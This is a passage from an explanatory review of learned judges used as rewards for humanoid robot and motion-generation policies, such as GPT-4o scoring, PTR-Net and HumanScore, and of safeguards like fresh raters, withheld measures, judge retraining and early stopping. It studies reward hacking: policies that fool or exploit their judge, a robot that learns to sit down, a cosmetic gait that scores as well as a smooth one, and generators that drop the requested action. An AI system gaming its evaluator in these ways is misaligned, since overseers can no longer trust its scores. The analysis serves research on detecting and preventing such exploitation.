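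In tests on about 100 clips each, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of GPT-4o tended to give higher scores to clips with higher joint acceleration, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.82. Fu and colleagues suggest that the models mistake large, energetic movements for confident walking. But the clips came from only two policies, one rougher than the other, so the models may have scored the rougher policy higher for another reason, such as its posture.

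Training on the visual score without the smoothness correction raised joint acceleration by 136% while the visual scores improved. The design of the reward makes it doubtful that the policy was exploiting its judge, because the program adds the same number at every step until the next clip, whatever the robot does. A score of 6, for example, adds 0.05 per step. As Fu and colleagues acknowledge, such a reward can change only how much the policy gains from staying upright, and cannot favour a particular gait. When they varied the weight of the score fourfold in the full system, with 30 runs at each setting, joint acceleration stayed the same to within 0.2%.

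The clearest failure came from a pilot run that weighted the visual score more heavily. The humanoid was still falling over, so GPT-4o returned scores near zero, which subtract about 0.4 from the reward at every step, and the policy ended up sitting down. Fu and colleagues now cut the weight to a fifth when trials are very short.

Fu and colleagues also tested whether a cosmetic gait could fool the judge by training a policy to keep its torso upright and swing its arms evenly, with no limit on how roughly its legs moved. GPT-4o gave it an average of 5.01, against 4.92 for the smoother policy, although its joint acceleration was almost five times as high. Because the cosmetic gait did not score clearly higher, they conclude that it did not fool the judge. A designer might reasonably conclude the opposite, since nearly equal scores give no reason to choose the smooth gait. The cosmetic policy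 was also never trained on GPT-4o's scores, so the test does not show what a policy would do if it were trained to maximize them.

The gains in smoothness are uncertain too. In one long run, the complete system reduced joint acceleration by 59.5% relative to an earlier method, but trials in that run lasted only 1.9 seconds on average, so the measurements cover a few steps at most. Across three fresh runs, the reduction was 7.2% and not significant.

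### Judges that could become rewards

Li and colleagues propose PTR-Net, their predictor of human-likeness ratings, as a reward for training humanoid robots. It is unclear whether anyone has tried this. The network gives one score to a five-second clip, so for a policy that acts 50 times a second, training would have to determine which of 250 actions were responsible for the score. The score also doesn't depend on travel through the room, so it wouldn't drop if the robot walked on the spot or slid its feet. A separate reward for speed would stop the robot from walking on the spot but not from sliding its feet.

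*HumanTracker* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces HumanScore, a judge that might suit robots better. Six doctoral researchers in humanoid robotics compared pairs of simulated robots copying the same recorded motion, and HumanScore learned from 12,000 such pairs. Its input includes the forces under the feet and the recording the robot was supposed to follow, so a policy that dropped the requested action should lose points, unlike a generator trained on MotionCritic.

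HumanScore also differs from joint error in a plausible way. On motions that involve objects or surroundings, the controller SONIC had a larger joint error than TWIST2 (0.128 against 0.111 radians) but a higher HumanScore (54.6 against 28.3). Liu and colleagues present HumanScore as an evaluation measure. It was trained on the movements of four existing controllers, so a policy trained to raise its HumanScore could soon move in ways that none of them did.

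### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Fresh raters are the most direct check, because a generator cannot have learned to exploit people who took no part in training. In Wang's experiment, 36 comparisons were enough to detect a large improvement. If raters preferred one version only 60% of the time, a study would need about 190 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *PhyMotion* (2026), which trains a video generator on a reward for physically plausible human movement, used 1,487 pairs of videos and found that people preferred the trained model to all the alternatives. Raters can still miss what the experiment hides from them, as the hidden instructions in Wang's study show.

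Measures withheld from training can reveal some of what raters miss. The drop in recognised actions is the best example, since neither the critic nor the volunteers could have detected it. Training does not always cause such a drop. In *PhyMotion*, the share of videos that Gemini judged to show the complete action rose from 13.9% to 21.5% after training. Chen and colleagues also kept the expert's reward out of training and used it only as a test. A withheld measure loses some of its value each time a designer uses it to choose between versions, though much more slowly than if the policy trained on it.

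Some designers include the task in the reward instead of checking it afterwards. *MotionRFT* (2026) trains one network to score realism, agreement with the text and human preference. *PhysMoDPO* (2026) counts one motion as better than another only if it scores higher on every part of the reward. The paper includes task terms because physical criteria alone could favour a figure that doesn't move. If smoothing a throw turned it into some other motion, the result would not count as an improvement, provided one of the terms measures the action.

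Retraining the judge on the policy's own output addresses the cause of the problem more directly. If the policy finds the odd pose that the judge overrates by 20 points, the pose appears in the next set of comparisons, and people can mark it as bad. Chen and colleagues updated their judge throughout training but did not compare it with a frozen one, so their results do not show how much the updates help. Their new labels also come from the same language model as the old ones, so retraining will not correct for faults that the model consistently misses.

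Early stopping is the easiest safeguard, and *EasyTune* recommends using performance on held-out data to decide when to stop. In Wang's experiment, stopping at step 600 would have kept most of the improvement that raters saw, with no measured loss of the requested actions. The critic's score would have been the wrong guide because it was highest at step 700, when the Fréchet distance and foot contact were at their worst. All these figures come from a single fine-tuning run, and another run might start losing actions earlier or later, so a designer would have to monitor the withheld measures in each run instead of stopping at a fixed step.
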